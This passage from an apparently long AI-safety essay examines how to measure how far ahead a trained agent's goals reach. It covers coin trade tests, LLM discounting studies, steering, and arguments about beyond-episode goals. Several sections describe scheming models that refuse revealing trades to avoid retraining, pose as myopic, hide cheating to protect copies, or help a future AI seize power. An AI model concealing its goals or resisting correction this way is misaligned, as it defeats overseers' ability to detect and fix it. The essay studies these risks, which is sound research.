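The coins should also have no other use during the wait. If an agent can invest a coin and earn 1% per step, it will have more than 3 coins after 111 steps. An agent that cares only about its final wealth should then take one coin now rather than wait that long for 3. Tannira and Bettencourt note that slower growth in a reward looks the same from outside as faster discounting. This is a problem in the produce business, where the agent can use cash in hand to buy stock.

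Watching an agent do its ordinary work is a poor substitute for such offers, because several different preferences often fit the same behaviour equally well. A buyer that protects its customers may value next month's orders, or it may value having few complaints today. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out an agent's preferences from its behaviour, for agents that discount hyperbolically or in other non-exponential ways.

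*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) describes a toy problem with demonstrations from only two expert policies. Every combination of discount factors that the researchers tried could fit the behaviour with a suitable reward function, but about 40% of these reward functions generalized badly to new tasks. A horizon test therefore needs many offers that keep the kind of reward the same and vary only its amount and delay.

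### A trade test for a small agent

Suppose an agent is trained with a discount factor (γ) of 0.999 to collect coins in a simple world where every episode ends after 100 steps. The world contains deposit boxes that take 1 coin and return 3 after the number of steps shown on the lid. During training, every box pays out before the episode ends. If a box paid out later, the agent would lose its coin, so training would teach it to avoid such boxes and would change the goal that the researchers want to measure.

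The researchers then freeze the agent's weights and move it to a world that lasts 5,000 steps, with boxes that pay after anything from one step to several thousand. They also show the agent a calendar. In training each step covered one day, and in some of the tests it covers ten. The longest wait that the agent accepts depends on what its goal has followed:

| What the goal follows | Box offered at the start | Box offered at step 90 | Box offered at the start, ten days per step |
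|---|---|---|---|
| The step on which episodes ended | 100 steps | 10 steps | 100 steps |
| The date on which episodes ended | 100 steps | 10 steps | 10 steps |
| A moving window as long as an episode | 100 steps | 100 steps | 100 steps |
| The discount factor, applied per step | 1,098 steps | 1,098 steps | 1,098 steps |
| No limit | Every wait offered | Every wait offered | Every wait offered |

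An agent that had learned exactly the training objective would behave as in the first row. The moving window counts as a beyond-episode goal because at step 90 it extends to step 190. A goal that adopts the discount factor but ignores the end of the episode also counts as one.

The predictions in the table assume that the learning algorithm treated step 100 as the true end of the episode. If it bootstrapped at step 100 instead, the training horizon extended past that step, and a switching delay of 1,098 steps would show only that the goal's horizon matched the training horizon.

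Researchers can also repeat the training with episodes of 50 and 200 steps. A limit tied to episode length should halve with the shorter episodes and double with the longer ones, while a limit set by the discount factor should not change. The last column shows whether the limit is counted in steps or in days. Offering 9 coins instead of 3 should double the wait the agent will accept only if it discounts by a constant factor.

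### Refusals and acceptances that mislead

An agent may turn down a delayed reward because it cannot work out that the reward will come. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) describes a planning agent that chose between instant and delayed rewards under several kinds of discounting. Its plans ended in zeros because it could look only ten steps ahead and did not notice another reward after that. Someone who saw only its choices could conclude that it did not care about rewards more than ten steps away.

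In the same study, an agent with one hyperbolic setting always planned to take the instant reward once more and then leave to collect the delayed one. It made the same plan at every step, so it never left. Its behaviour suggested that it had no interest in the delayed reward, even though its plan favoured that reward. A deposit box avoids some of this problem because the agent commits with a single action and can't put off the decision afterwards.

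To check whether the agent simply lacks the skill, researchers could train a copy of it on much longer episodes, in which late rewards count. If the copy still fails to use boxes that give their reward after 500 steps, the original agent's failure to use them is weak evidence about its goal.

False beliefs are harder to rule out. Every world the agent trained in ended at step 100. If it expects the new one to end there too, it should refuse any box that pays out after that step, even if it wants as many coins as possible over all time. Uncertainty about when the world will end also shortens the switching delay, because a constant chance of the world ending acts like a lower discount factor. Tannira and Bettencourt count the risk of losing a reward as one of the main sources of discounting. An agent that doesn't discount at all, but thinks each step has a 1% chance of being the last, will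 wait at most 109 steps for 3 coins. If it also had a γ of 0.99, it would wait at most about 55.

Researchers can freeze the weights of an agent with memory and run it past step 100 several times before offering it any boxes. If it then starts to accept long waits, its earlier refusals probably came from its beliefs about when the episode would end. With a language model, they can state how long the world lasts and ask the model to repeat the date of the last payment, though a correct answer does not prove that it believes the statement.

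Acceptances can also mislead. In training, tripling a coin was always worth the wait, because even after 100 steps the 3 coins had a discounted value of about 2.7, so the agent never had a reason to read the number on the lid. It may have learned to use every box it meets, and in the longer world this habit would look like a goal with an unlimited horizon. Training should therefore include some boxes with poor returns. A box that pays 1.05 coins is worth using only if it pays within 48 steps, so an agent that does well with such boxes must be taking the delay into account. The test could also include boxes that pay only after the world has closed. An agent that accepts those either has not understood the offer or does not expect the world to close.

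### Asking language models about money

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of 30 language models, using written prompts. Each of the 960 prompts offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years. Most prompts also stated when the outcome would count. If that was one, two or five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time.

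Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the small model at the centre of the study, chose the sum that could not arrive 47 to 53% of the time. The split was nearly even because the model mostly picked whichever option came first. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues swapped the order, it gave the same answer in at most 6% of cases. Several leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the Claude family, made the sensible choice 95 to 100% of the time.

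The Claude models chose the smaller sum for almost every deadline under ten years and the larger one at ten. Rios-Sialer and colleagues attribute this to a simple cut-off rather than reasoning about what could be paid in time. But the large payment always came after exactly ten years, so a model that reasoned about payment dates would also switch at ten. Moving the payment to year seven would show which explanation is correct. Either way, the test measures a model's ability to take a deadline into account, not how much it values the future.

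Rios-Sialer and colleagues measured how steeply models discount delayed rewards, using a questionnaire designed for people with 27 choices between a sum today and a larger sum later. They estimated the hyperbolic discount rate, k, at between 0.0016 and 0.0041 per day for the models, against 0.013 for a human comparison group. The models discounted three to eight times less steeply than people, or five to eight times if we exclude a model that had been playing the part of a heroin user. A person with the human rate would wait up to about five months for three times the money, and a model with a k of 0.0016 would wait up to nearly three and a half years.

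A second method gave the opposite result. For each of the 27 questions, Rios-Sialer and colleagues varied the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find the amount at which the model switched its choice. Qwen3-4B now had an average discount rate k of 0.076, nearly six times the human rate. When it reasoned before answering, it switched on only 10 of the 27 questions. In one case it took $31 now over $620 in a week, and in another it cited inflation as a reason not to wait a week for $85. The larger Qwen3-8B, in the role of the heroin user, chose to wait 117 days for $54 it could have had immediately.

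A model whose patience depends this much on the method may have no stable time preference to measure. Other studies are no more consistent. *LLM economicus?* (2024) tested models with sums of up to $1,000 and delays from one month to 50 years, and all of them discounted more steeply than people. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested whether models follow a basic rule, that they should be more willing to wait when the extra payment is larger and the delay is shorter. Most did not, including several that reason before answering.

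*Utility Engineering* (2025) found a more regular pattern. It had models choose between $1,000 now and larger sums up to 60 months later, then worked out how steeply each model discounted the later sums. GPT-4o's choices closely matched a hyperbolic curve, and hyperbolic curves fitted larger models better than smaller ones. The paper takes this as a sign that larger models place considerable weight on the future.

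The shape of a curve isn't enough to support that conclusion. A hyperbolic curve shows only that discounting slows down as the delay grows, and a hyperbolic discounter can still be extremely impatient. With a k of 1 per month, it would need 61 times as much money to wait 60 months. The main analysis also left out models whose choices did not form a consistent curve, so it cannot show how common consistent preferences are. And since people tend to discount hyperbolically, a larger model might fit the curve better only because it imitates human choices better.

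The money in all these studies is hypothetical, so the model gives up no reward by choosing to wait. Its answers may come from training text about interest rates, emergencies and good financial habits. The studies also test finished models and don't vary the episode length or discount factor used in training. Even a perfect measurement of GPT-4o's patience would not show whether it came from human text, a training horizon or instructions to be helpful.

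### Looking inside the model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also searched Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 for the parts that determine these choices. They used activation patching, which copies internal signals from one run of a model into another to see which ones change the answer. Several methods pointed to layers 17 to 35, in the second half of the network, and especially to layer 24.

Inside this region, the model's signals formed groups ordered by time span, from seconds to centuries. As the prompt ended and the answer began, the signals separated into two groups, one for each choice. The model therefore represented far more about time than its erratic answers suggested, but most of this concerned time spans written in the prompt. When the prompts stated no deadline, a narrower set of components, around layers 21 and 22, mattered most, although this finding rests on only ten pairs of prompts. A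 researcher who wants to measure a goal horizon from a network's internal signals would need to distinguish signals about the model's own goals from signals about time spans in the prompt.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a long-term direction to these signals at layer 22, a technique called steering. This multiplied the model's relative odds of giving a long-term answer by about 3.4.

Mráz and Shenk (2026) got stronger steering results with the much larger Qwen3-32B in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They took the average difference between the model's internal signals for long-term and short-term answers to 400 questions, then added or subtracted it while the model answered new ones. The new questions were about whether a user should take one sum of money now or another after a delay of one hour to ten years.

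On average, without steering, the later sum had to be 2.67 times the immediate one before the model recommended waiting. Steering towards the long term lowered this ratio to 1.12, and steering towards the short term raised it to 8.34. For a ten-year delay, the ratios under the two kinds of steering differed by a factor of more than 56. Steering in a random direction had smaller effects that did not consistently favour either option.

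This is good evidence that something in the model controls its advice about waiting. It is weaker evidence about the model's goals, since the money belongs to the user and the model gains nothing from either choice. Mráz and Shenk also warn that their long-term answers tended to be more abstract and strategic than the short-term ones, so the direction may represent those qualities as well as patience.

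Steering also affected the model's ability. On TravelPlanner, a test of planning trips, moderate steering towards the long term helped the model pass more common-sense checks. Short-term steering and the strongest long-term steering both hurt its performance. Because patience and planning skill may change together, researchers who find that longer episodes raise the switching delay should test planning skill separately.

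Researchers could still use steered models to check the trade test, by running it on one copy steered towards the short term and another steered towards the long term. If the test could not distinguish the two copies, it would be unlikely to detect a smaller difference caused by training.

### A test that compared differently trained models

An earlier proposal, in the forum post *Steering Behaviour* (Murphy and Kinniment, 2022), dealt with much shorter horizons. Murphy and Kinniment asked whether language models are myopic, meaning that they choose each token only to do well on that token. A non-myopic model might accept a worse token now to improve the whole answer. They expected fine-tuning on whole answers to produce non-myopia, because the score for an early token then depends on what follows it.

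In one experiment, researchers told models to choose at random between two answers labelled A and B, one offensive and one friendly, and measured only the probability of the letter. The letters are harmless, so a model that avoided the offensive answer's letter seemed to be looking ahead. Across more than 1,000 prompts, three of the four fine-tuned InstructGPT models favoured the friendly answer, while the GPT-3 models they were built from showed almost no preference.

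Murphy and Kinniment then realized that a myopic model could do the same. The offensive text appears next to its letter in the prompt, so the model might avoid the letter by association. They planned a follow-up to compare prompts where the letter alone would be a complete answer with prompts where the model would also have to repeat the offensive text after the letter. Stronger avoidance of the letter in the second case would suggest the model was taking later tokens into account.

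This comparison comes closest to varying the training horizon of the language model measurements described here, because it covers models before and after training on whole answers. But fine-tuning changed much else, including how the models treated offensive text. OpenAI also clarified that it had trained most of these InstructGPT models to imitate human demonstrations and highly rated answers, not with reinforcement learning. The comparison therefore cannot isolate the effect of rewarding later tokens.

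One commenter on the post argued that even the follow-up might not identify non-myopia. A model that merely predicts a polite assistant's words would also avoid the letter, because offensive words are likely to follow it. Murphy and Kinniment replied that this explanation fits best when the prompt asks for politeness, and they would look for avoidance without such a request. Another commenter doubted that looking ahead within a sentence has much to do with the horizons that matter for actions. Standard software can already search for the best whole sentence instead of the best next word, and the commenter found it hard to believe that this would affect a model's safety.

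The second objection is more serious for measuring time horizons. If a model was trained on whole answers, its incentivized episode includes the whole answer, so even a clear positive result would show only that the model had learned what training rewarded. Aidan O'Gara, commenting on a draft, suggested a stronger test. A model might write one answer in a way that biases a reviewer, and so raise the scores of later answers whose prompts do not include the first one. If the model gave up some reward on the first answer to do this, and training had never rewarded doing so, that would be evidence of a beyond-episode goal.

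Even then, the far-sighted behaviour might belong to a character the model is playing. A commenter raised this problem under *Testing for Consequence-Blindness in LLMs*, a later post that draws on the unit tests by Krueger and colleagues. The heroin-user role shows how easily a role can change a model's apparent patience. The commenter suggested looking for behaviour that stays the same across a surprisingly wide range of prompts. For a trade test, this would mean giving a model the same offers in many different roles and checking whether the switching delay stays the same.

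### Why a model might refuse on purpose

A model with situational awareness may understand what the test is for. Suppose its goal reaches years ahead, and it can take 1 coin now or 3 coins after the episode ends. Waiting would get it 2 more coins but reveal that it cares about what happens after the episode, and its developers might then retrain it.

If the model expects to gain 1,000 coins over its future by keeping its goal, and revealing that goal by accepting the trade raises the chance of retraining by 1 percentage point, it loses 10 coins on average by accepting. With these numbers, it should refuse whenever accepting raises the chance of retraining by more than 0.2 percentage points. The further ahead the goal reaches, the more the model has to lose and the smaller the added risk needed to make it refuse, so the most far-sighted models could appear to have the shortest horizons.

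Carlsmith warns that a capable schemer might pose as a model that wants only reward on the current episode, which in the deposit-box world would mean refusing every payment after step 100. Researchers could check for this by measuring the model's situational awareness and switching delay at several points in training. If the delay suddenly fell to the length of an episode just as the model came to understand its situation, they would have reason to suspect concealment. But the delay could also fall because the model had worked out when the episode ends.

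Carlsmith describes two ways of testing models that may be hiding their goals. A trap deceives the model into thinking it can safely reveal itself, for example by making a test look like ordinary use. He suggests training one model to recognize fake situations and another to make them more convincing. An honest test offers the model, without deception and in a secure setting, enough of what it aims for that pursuing its goal openly is better than waiting.

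In the example, the model would accept the trade if the later payment were more than 11 coins, because the gain would exceed the expected cost of 10. But the developers do not know what the model expects from its future, and if its goal reaches far enough ahead, any offer they can afford could be too small. The model would also have to trust them to pay after the episode.

Mráz and Shenk note that a model may be hard to evaluate from its outputs alone if its internal horizon differs from the one it presents. Their method cannot yet solve this problem, because they built their direction from the difference between short-term and long-term answers. A model that refuses a trade to protect a ten-year plan gives a short-term answer, and nobody has shown that the direction would reveal the plan.

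## Should a learned goal stop where training stops?

A trade test could show that an agent trained on 100-step episodes still cares about coins that arrive at step 300. Researchers disagree about whether to expect this. Some think a goal should end with the episode because nothing later affected training, while others see no reason for it to end there. Their arguments also imply different results when episodes get longer or the discount factor changes, so a horizon experiment could provide evidence against some of these arguments.

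### Training never pays for what comes later

The argument that a model's goals will stay within the training horizon has two premises. Events after the incentivized episode can't affect the updates, so training never rewards a model for caring about them. And if the model gives up reward during the episode for something later, the updates weaken whatever led it to do so. Concern for later events therefore never helps the model in training and sometimes hurts it. Carlsmith notes that this argument is as strong for month-long episodes as for five-minute ones.

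Rohin Shah, who heads alignment and safety work on advanced AI at Google DeepMind and was the lead author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, agreed in a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that developers could easily accidentally train a model to deceive them. But he does not expect companies to run reinforcement learning on year-long tasks, only on tasks of perhaps a week or a month at most. He therefore expects a model, by default, to learn to take any chance of a high score by the end of that period. To him, wanting to take over the world seems to require a goal with a much longer horizon. Shah knows of no argument that rules out deception carrying over from short tasks to long ones, so he calls it plausible, but not the default.

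However, a week of training can cover more than a week of consequences. A fast-forwarded simulation could fit a simulated year or more into that week, and a model that measures time in simulated days might learn a horizon of that length. A company could also reward the model immediately, based on the company's best guess about the results, then correct that reward over the following months as the results come in. Training would stay fast, but the incentivized episode would extend to the last correction.

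Chances to make far-sighted sacrifices may also be too rare for the penalty to matter. Suppose one episode in 1,000 lets a model give up a coin now for a gain after the episode ends. A run of 100 updates with 16 episodes each would contain only one or two such chances, too few to teach the model much.

If the argument is right, the goal horizon should lengthen along with the training horizon and never extend past it.

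### Goals without a time limit

The opposing argument is that a goal has no time limit unless something adds one. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that has five minutes to solve a maths problem. "Solve the problem I've been given" seems a natural goal for it to learn, and that goal doesn't include a five-minute limit. Making the model indifferent to later events would take extra work, which developers may not know how to do. Carlsmith compares the model to people who discount the future only because it is uncertain or beyond their control.

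The forum post *Non-myopia stories* gives simplicity as one reason why an AI might come to care about more than the current episode. In its example, an AI earns reward for the stamps it collects each day. The goal "maximize stamps indefinitely" is simpler than "maximize stamps up until 11:59 pm today" because it does not specify an end time. If training favours simple goals, it may favour the unlimited one.

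But a short-range goal does not always need a stated limit. Carlsmith points out that a model might care only that its answer is honest. That goal concerns the answer itself, so it gives the model no reason to care about what happens afterwards, even if the model has no concept of an episode. The maths goal could be to write a correct solution, or it could be for the world to contain one. Only the second gives the model a reason to act beyond the episode.

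Simplicity is also little help in predicting intermediate horizons. In a footnote, Carlsmith doubts that "five minutes" is meaningfully simpler than "a month". The simplicity argument therefore predicts goals with no time limit, whatever the episode length, and gives no reason to expect a model trained on months-long episodes to have a longer horizon than one trained on minutes-long episodes.

Carlsmith describes two ways an unlimited goal might form. A model that collects gold coins may learn to want coins over all time, because this goal earns as much reward as wanting coins only within the episode, as long as the model is unaware of other episodes or has few chances to trade coins now for coins later. Or the model may begin with a mix of habits and impulses in favour of coins, and only later reflect on them and decide that it wants as many coins as possible, forever. Some people have arrived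 at very long-term goals by reflecting on ethics, but Carlsmith doubts that this is good evidence about AI, since many people manage demanding work without such reflection, and people who do reflect often still choose short-term goals.

At least early in training, developers can discourage goals that reach past the episode by offering the model a choice between coins in this episode and more coins afterwards, then penalizing the choice to wait. Even without such offers, a model that spends effort on distant consequences may lose some reward. Carlsmith sees this as a reason for optimism, but he is unsure whether the offers would be varied enough, or the pressure strong enough, to remove such goals reliably. The method may also fail once a model has situational awareness, because the model could take the immediate coins to protect its long-range goal, leaving no far-sighted choice to penalize.

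This remedy suggests a way to compare the two arguments. Researchers could train one group of agents in a world with many trades whose benefits come after the episode ends, and another group in a world with none. If goals have no default limit, agents in the second group should accept very long waits, while those in the first should have learned not to wait past the end of the episode. If goals stay inside the training horizon by default, neither group should wait past that point.

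A commenter under *Non-myopia stories* said that, to their knowledge, nobody had shown that concern for later episodes can arise without an outer loop of training. Another pointed to the Q-learners that sometimes cooperated with their past selves in the experiment by Krueger and colleagues. That exception does not help the argument much, because those learners stored only an average reward for each action and had no goal that could be limited or unlimited in time.

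A third commenter questioned whether training on stamps would produce a stamp maximizer, and suggested it might instead produce a system that repeats whatever behaviour brought stamps in the past. Someone replied that training would favour planning, because a planner can adjust before it suffers a loss and so would do better. A similar dispute about current language models appears in *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, where one participant sees only leftover habits from training and another thinks the evidence increasingly contradicts this. If a model has only habits, a trade test may have no stable horizon to measure.

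### Long tasks as practice

Carlsmith also thinks that longer episodes make beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely, even though training still doesn't reward anything that happens after the episode. He contrasts two pictures of how a model pursues goals. In one, the model has a general-purpose mechanism for achieving goals, and training can give it a long-range goal as easily as a short-range one. In the other, which he calls messy, pursuing a distant goal also takes suitable habits of attention, beliefs and rules of thumb. In that case, a model trained on month-long tasks would already have many of these. It would be used to reasoning about distant consequences and better at predicting them, so training would have to change less to produce a beyond-episode goal.

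He holds this view tentatively. An especially speculative point he adds is that long tasks might lead a model to think more about events beyond the episode, and its goals could then attach to those events. He also has what he calls a very hazy intuition, which he does not know how to justify, that a model trained to care about a month or a year is more likely to start caring about the indefinite future than one trained on five minutes. But he stresses that a month is still far from a trillion years, since no training on Earth could penalize a model for neglecting distant galaxies.

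According to Carlsmith, short episodes could build the same habits if developers reward behaviour that seems likely to produce good results years later. He concludes that training models to pursue long-term goals, in either long or short episodes, makes them more likely to develop the beyond-episode goals behind scheming.

Some evidence supports the premise that training with longer horizons builds habits. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares agents trained on command-line tasks with horizons labelled 4K, 8K, 12K and 16K. The 16K agent was the most persistent in recovering from errors, which helped on tasks that needed recovery, but it also kept going when it should have stopped. On one task that agents trained with shorter horizons could already handle, the 8K agent succeeded in five of eight attempts, while the 16K agent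 succeeded in three and took much longer runs. On another, the 16K agent often wrote a working script, noticed a small formatting problem, and then broke the script or got stuck making repeated corrections.

This behaviour shows that a habit outlasted its usefulness, but not that the agent cared about later consequences. An agent that keeps correcting a script may want only a finished script. The argument is missing a step from habits of long-range work to long-range goals, and Carlsmith offers an intuition for that step but no mechanism.

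If the habits argument is right, the share of models whose goals reach further ahead than their training did should rise with episode length. The way researchers compress time should also matter. A model that makes daily decisions for three simulated months practices long-range reasoning, but it gets almost no such practice if the simulation skips ahead with the line "three months later", even if the reward for waiting is the same.

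Researchers could test the effect of practice separately by giving one group of models short episodes full of long-range forecasting questions. The researchers would already know the answers, so they could score each forecast immediately. If these models became more willing to wait for their own rewards, practice in thinking ahead would be enough to make a goal reach further into the future. Carlsmith assumes that the models he discusses are goal-directed and situationally aware, but an experimenter would have to check this, because longer tasks might also encourage both.

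### Discounting past the boundary

Evan Hubinger predicted more specifically that a far-sighted system could appear even if nothing in training rewarded far-sightedness, because such systems might be simpler or easier for training to find. He was commenting on a forum post by Dai (2019), *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, about an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Its developers score some of its answers against labels they produced independently. Dai wanted the oracle to care only about its score on the current episode, and listed as an unsolved risk that training might produce something else.

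Dai doubted that a learned goal would extend past the training episode. A network probably has some weights that control how far-sighted it is. If concern for later episodes lowers the score on the current one, each small update should reduce that concern until the model is fully myopic.

Hubinger replied that reinforcement learning discounts rewards over the steps within an episode, but not between episodes. Instead, the agent is not supposed to optimize past the end of the episode at all. But that boundary is artificial if the agent acts in the real world, where its actions in one episode can affect the next. Hubinger thought the natural generalization would be for the agent to keep using something like its discount factor beyond the boundary.

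Dai was thinking of an oracle whose episodes need not contain separate steps, and asked why developers couldn't also set the discount factor within episodes to zero. That could work for a system that gives one answer and stops, but the produce buyer could not then learn to protect customers in week one for the sake of orders in week four.

Dai's earlier objection is harder to dismiss, but it depends on training being able to reduce concern for the next episode without also reducing concern for later steps in this one. If the same weights control both, lowering them would make the agent neglect step 60 of a 100-step episode and lose reward, so the updates would leave them unchanged. For its concern to stop at the end of the episode, the agent would have to learn where the episode ends. It could learn this if it can see the remaining time, but might have no way to without a clock.

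Other comments in the thread discussed how much the training algorithm matters. A commenter, Ofer, imagined an algorithm that scrambles the whole network whenever the network fails an episode and otherwise leaves it unchanged. After a long run, the surviving network would be one that succeeds in every future episode, including by preparing for them in advance. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that most algorithms in use are known to at least roughly optimize the reward of each episode. Ofer agreed that the example did not apply to gradient descent, the usual method of computing small updates, but thought it might apply to evolutionary algorithms.

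Hubinger's argument predicts that the goal horizon will depend on the discount factor γ, not on episode length. But for most language models, γ is 1. A model that kept applying that factor after the episode ended would not discount the future at all, so the argument would predict the same unlimited goal as the argument from simplicity. To test which argument is right, researchers would have to train some language models with a lower γ.

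### When a longer goal scores better

The arguments so far concern goals that come to reach further ahead for reasons unrelated to hiding from developers. Carlsmith also considers whether training might lengthen a model's goal because a far-sighted model would behave in ways that earn more reward. This requires a model that understands its training and has a goal that makes it earn less reward than it could. If that goal reached further ahead, the model would have a reason to behave well for now to avoid being modified. Its reward would rise, and the training updates would reinforce the longer-term goal.

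*Non-myopia stories* illustrates this with a stamp collector that wants only blue stamps. Each day it passes up stamps of other colours, so it earns less reward than it could. If it wanted blue stamps indefinitely, it might collect every colour during training, keep its goal intact, and go after blue stamps once training ended.

Training could instead correct the goal, so that the AI wanted all stamps. According to the post, this may be harder than removing a time limit, because training would have to write a possibly complex objective into the weights or make the AI's goal point to its own understanding of what the developers want.

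Carlsmith's main objection is that gradient descent cannot select a complete redesign for its eventual benefits, because it makes tiny changes to the weights and each change has to raise the reward. Suppose the stamp collector cares only about today, and the developers will be able to modify it for the next 100 days. If it also cared about tomorrow, it would still have no reason to hide, since the developers will be in control then too. The reward does not improve until the horizon extends past day 100, so training does not favor the smaller extensions that would have to come first.

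A gradual discount makes this obstacle smaller. Suppose that by hiding, the model would give up one blue stamp today but could collect 1,000 on day 100 if its goal survived. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, the later stamps are worth about 0.03 stamps now, so the model should not hide. At 0.94 they are worth about 2, so it should. This is a small increase in patience, but not hiding remains the better choice for most of it. If the model sometimes chooses at random, and hides more often as hiding becomes more attractive, even the early steps of the increase would raise its reward very slightly.

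Carlsmith also doubts that a change of goal would be enough. He imagines a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future. No tiny adjustment to the man's brain seems likely to make him devote himself to the distant future, because his habits and ways of thinking would have to change too. But Carlsmith does not rule the story out. Networks have so many weights that small improvements may add up to changes that nobody would expect, and people have wrongly assumed that eyes could not evolve in small steps.

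A mixed case avoids much of the difficulty. A long-range curiosity might arise by chance among a model's many drives and begin to motivate good behaviour in training. The updates could then devote more and more of the network to it, since each increase raises the reward. Here training strengthens a long-range goal that already exists, and Carlsmith would probably class it as one that arose independently.

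If training did search for any goal that makes a model cooperate with training, it might produce a desire for vast resources, but it could also produce a harmless goal. Carlsmith gives the odd example of a model that wants its developers to get raises and seeks high reward because this will help them.

*Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, gives another reason for doubt. A schemer has to reason that behaving well now serves a later goal, and to check whether this is still the best strategy. If that reasoning never changes the model's behaviour in training, it may gradually disappear, leaving a model that just wants to do well in training. However, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) points out that a competent model with a long-run goal will also try to get itself selected, because this serves its goal. High reward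 therefore does not show which kind of model training has produced.

If this argument is right, how far ahead a model's goals reach should change suddenly once the model understands its situation, rather than increase steadily with episode length. The change should also be hard to measure, because a model that understands its situation should refuse any trade that would reveal its goal.

### One episode or many

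Some models may pursue reward itself rather than coins, stamps or profit. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards a certain coding style and that another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The difference between the copies' behavior shows how much the model follows the grader, and it tended to grow during training.

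This is evidence that training can increase concern for what a grader rewards, but it does not show how far ahead that concern extends. Højmark and colleagues do not distinguish between wanting reward for its own sake and wanting it as a means to something else. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up from the same project, suggests that current models mostly want it for its own sake. A model that does so might still want reward only in the current episode, or across many episodes.

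A March 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, to which Alex Mallen of Redwood Research contributed, compares two kinds of reward-seeking model. An on-episode reward seeker pursues only the reward that reinforces its present actions, while a beyond-episode reward seeker pursues reward for a broader self, such as every copy of the model with the same weights.

The difference involves identity as well as time. Thousands of copies of a model can run at the same moment, each in its own episode, so a model could care about other episodes without looking a second ahead. Conversely, a model could care only about the score of its own episode but not mind when that score arrives:

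| Whose reward the model wants | Cares only about the near future | Cares however late the reward comes |
|---|---|---|
| Its own episode | Wants a high score soon | Would also welcome a better score that someone enters years later |
| Every copy with its weights | Would help copies that are running now | Would help future copies too, and has reason to protect its goal |

*Fitness-Seekers* describes a speculative risk from a model that will wait for a better score on its own episode. Such a model might help a future AI seize power in the hope that this AI would reward it retroactively. It could therefore behave much like a schemer even though it cares about only a single episode.

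The LessWrong post gives several reasons why models might start with a broad notion of self. Much of the text they learn from refers to a model by name, as a single entity, and companies then train a consistent character that all copies share. If this happens before most of the reinforcement learning, a model that starts to seek reward may seek it for all its copies. The post offers one piece of evidence, which it calls weak, from a model that researchers had built to exploit flaws in its rewards. When asked to write instructions for detecting such behaviour, the model reasoned about how to weaken them, although nobody would apply them to its current episode.

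Training could narrow a model's concern for other episodes when episodes affect one another. For example, developers may reward a model separately for confessing, after a task, that it cheated. A model that wants to protect its copies' future rewards might hide the cheating so that the developers don't fix the flaw, and it would then score badly on the confession. Or a model that shares a codebase with other copies might neglect its own work to help them. According to the post, current training seems to contain few such conflicts, so a concern for other episodes could survive without the model having to hide it.

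If reward within an episode often conflicts with reward beyond it, a beyond-episode reward seeker might learn to hide its broader goal, or training might turn it into an on-episode seeker. According to the post, this conversion could be easy because both kinds of model want reward and differ mainly in whose reward counts. To protect the broader goal, a model would also have to avoid covering for other copies, which is an easy way to gain reward elsewhere but exposes the goal to correction. However, the similarity between the two kinds of model could also let an on-episode seeker drift towards the broader goal after training, for example through notes that copies leave for one another. Models that hide the broader goal are also more likely to pass their developers' tests.

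Based on these considerations, the post gives a 55% chance to on-episode reward seekers, 25% to beyond-episode ones that protect their goal from change, and 20% to beyond-episode ones that do not. These are tentative personal estimates for models in the near future, and they assume that the model is one of these three kinds of reward seeker. Even so, they leave a 45% chance that such a model would care about more than one episode, which is much less reassuring than Shah's default.

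A 2026 experiment shows that scoring episodes separately can affect how a model treats its copies. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, researchers trained the language model Kimi K2.6 on choices equivalent to giving up 1 point so that a copy of itself gets 2. The two copies chose at the same time. For each prompt, the researchers collected 16 attempts and scored each one by the average points it would earn against the other 15.

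Each of the 16 attempts scores 1 if all cooperate and 0 if all defect. In any mixed group, a defector outscores a cooperator by 1 + 2/15, or about 1.13 points. With eight of each, for example, a defector scores about 1.07 and a cooperator about −0.07. The training method reinforces attempts that beat their group's average, so it pushed Kimi towards defection although universal cooperation would have earned more. Kimi agreed that cooperating with a copy was irrational in none of 20 tries before training and in 18 after 70 updates.

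No time passed between the sacrifice and the benefit in this game, so the change had nothing to do with patience. What Kimi cared about may not have changed either, because its reasons for cooperating included expecting its copy to make the same choice, which would benefit Kimi. Still, the same kind of scoring would disadvantage a model that gave up reward on its own episode to raise the reward on another.

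*Fitness-Seekers* defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, so a piece of work and a later confession about it are two episodes. If a model came to see its whole period of use as one episode, seizing power could become a plausible way to get a high score, even though the model would still be an on-episode reward seeker.

Models might also care about something smaller than an episode. A return-on-the-action seeker cares only about the discounted reward that will reinforce its present action. Language models are usually trained with one reward at the end and no discounting, and under those conditions it behaves exactly like an on-episode seeker. *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that MONA, which rewards each step separately, could favour the narrower goal. Such a model might be safer, since a single action gives it little opportunity to take over, though it could still cooperate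 with itself across actions.

An influence seeker instead wants to be the version that shapes the AI's behaviour in deployment, even if that means less reward now. Its horizon is roughly as long as the model selection process, which can be much longer than an episode. *Fitness-Seekers* warns that developers who keep removing visible reward seekers may end up with influence seekers or schemers, because the latter two try to avoid notice.

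The post also gives a reason to doubt that short-range goals will last if a model reflects on them. A goal such as immediate reward gives a model little reason to pass that goal on, while even a weak long-term goal gives it a reason to shape its future motives, so the long-term goal may replace the short-range one over time. If so, a trade test run right after training could give a correct result that later stops being true.

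### What varying the horizon could tell apart

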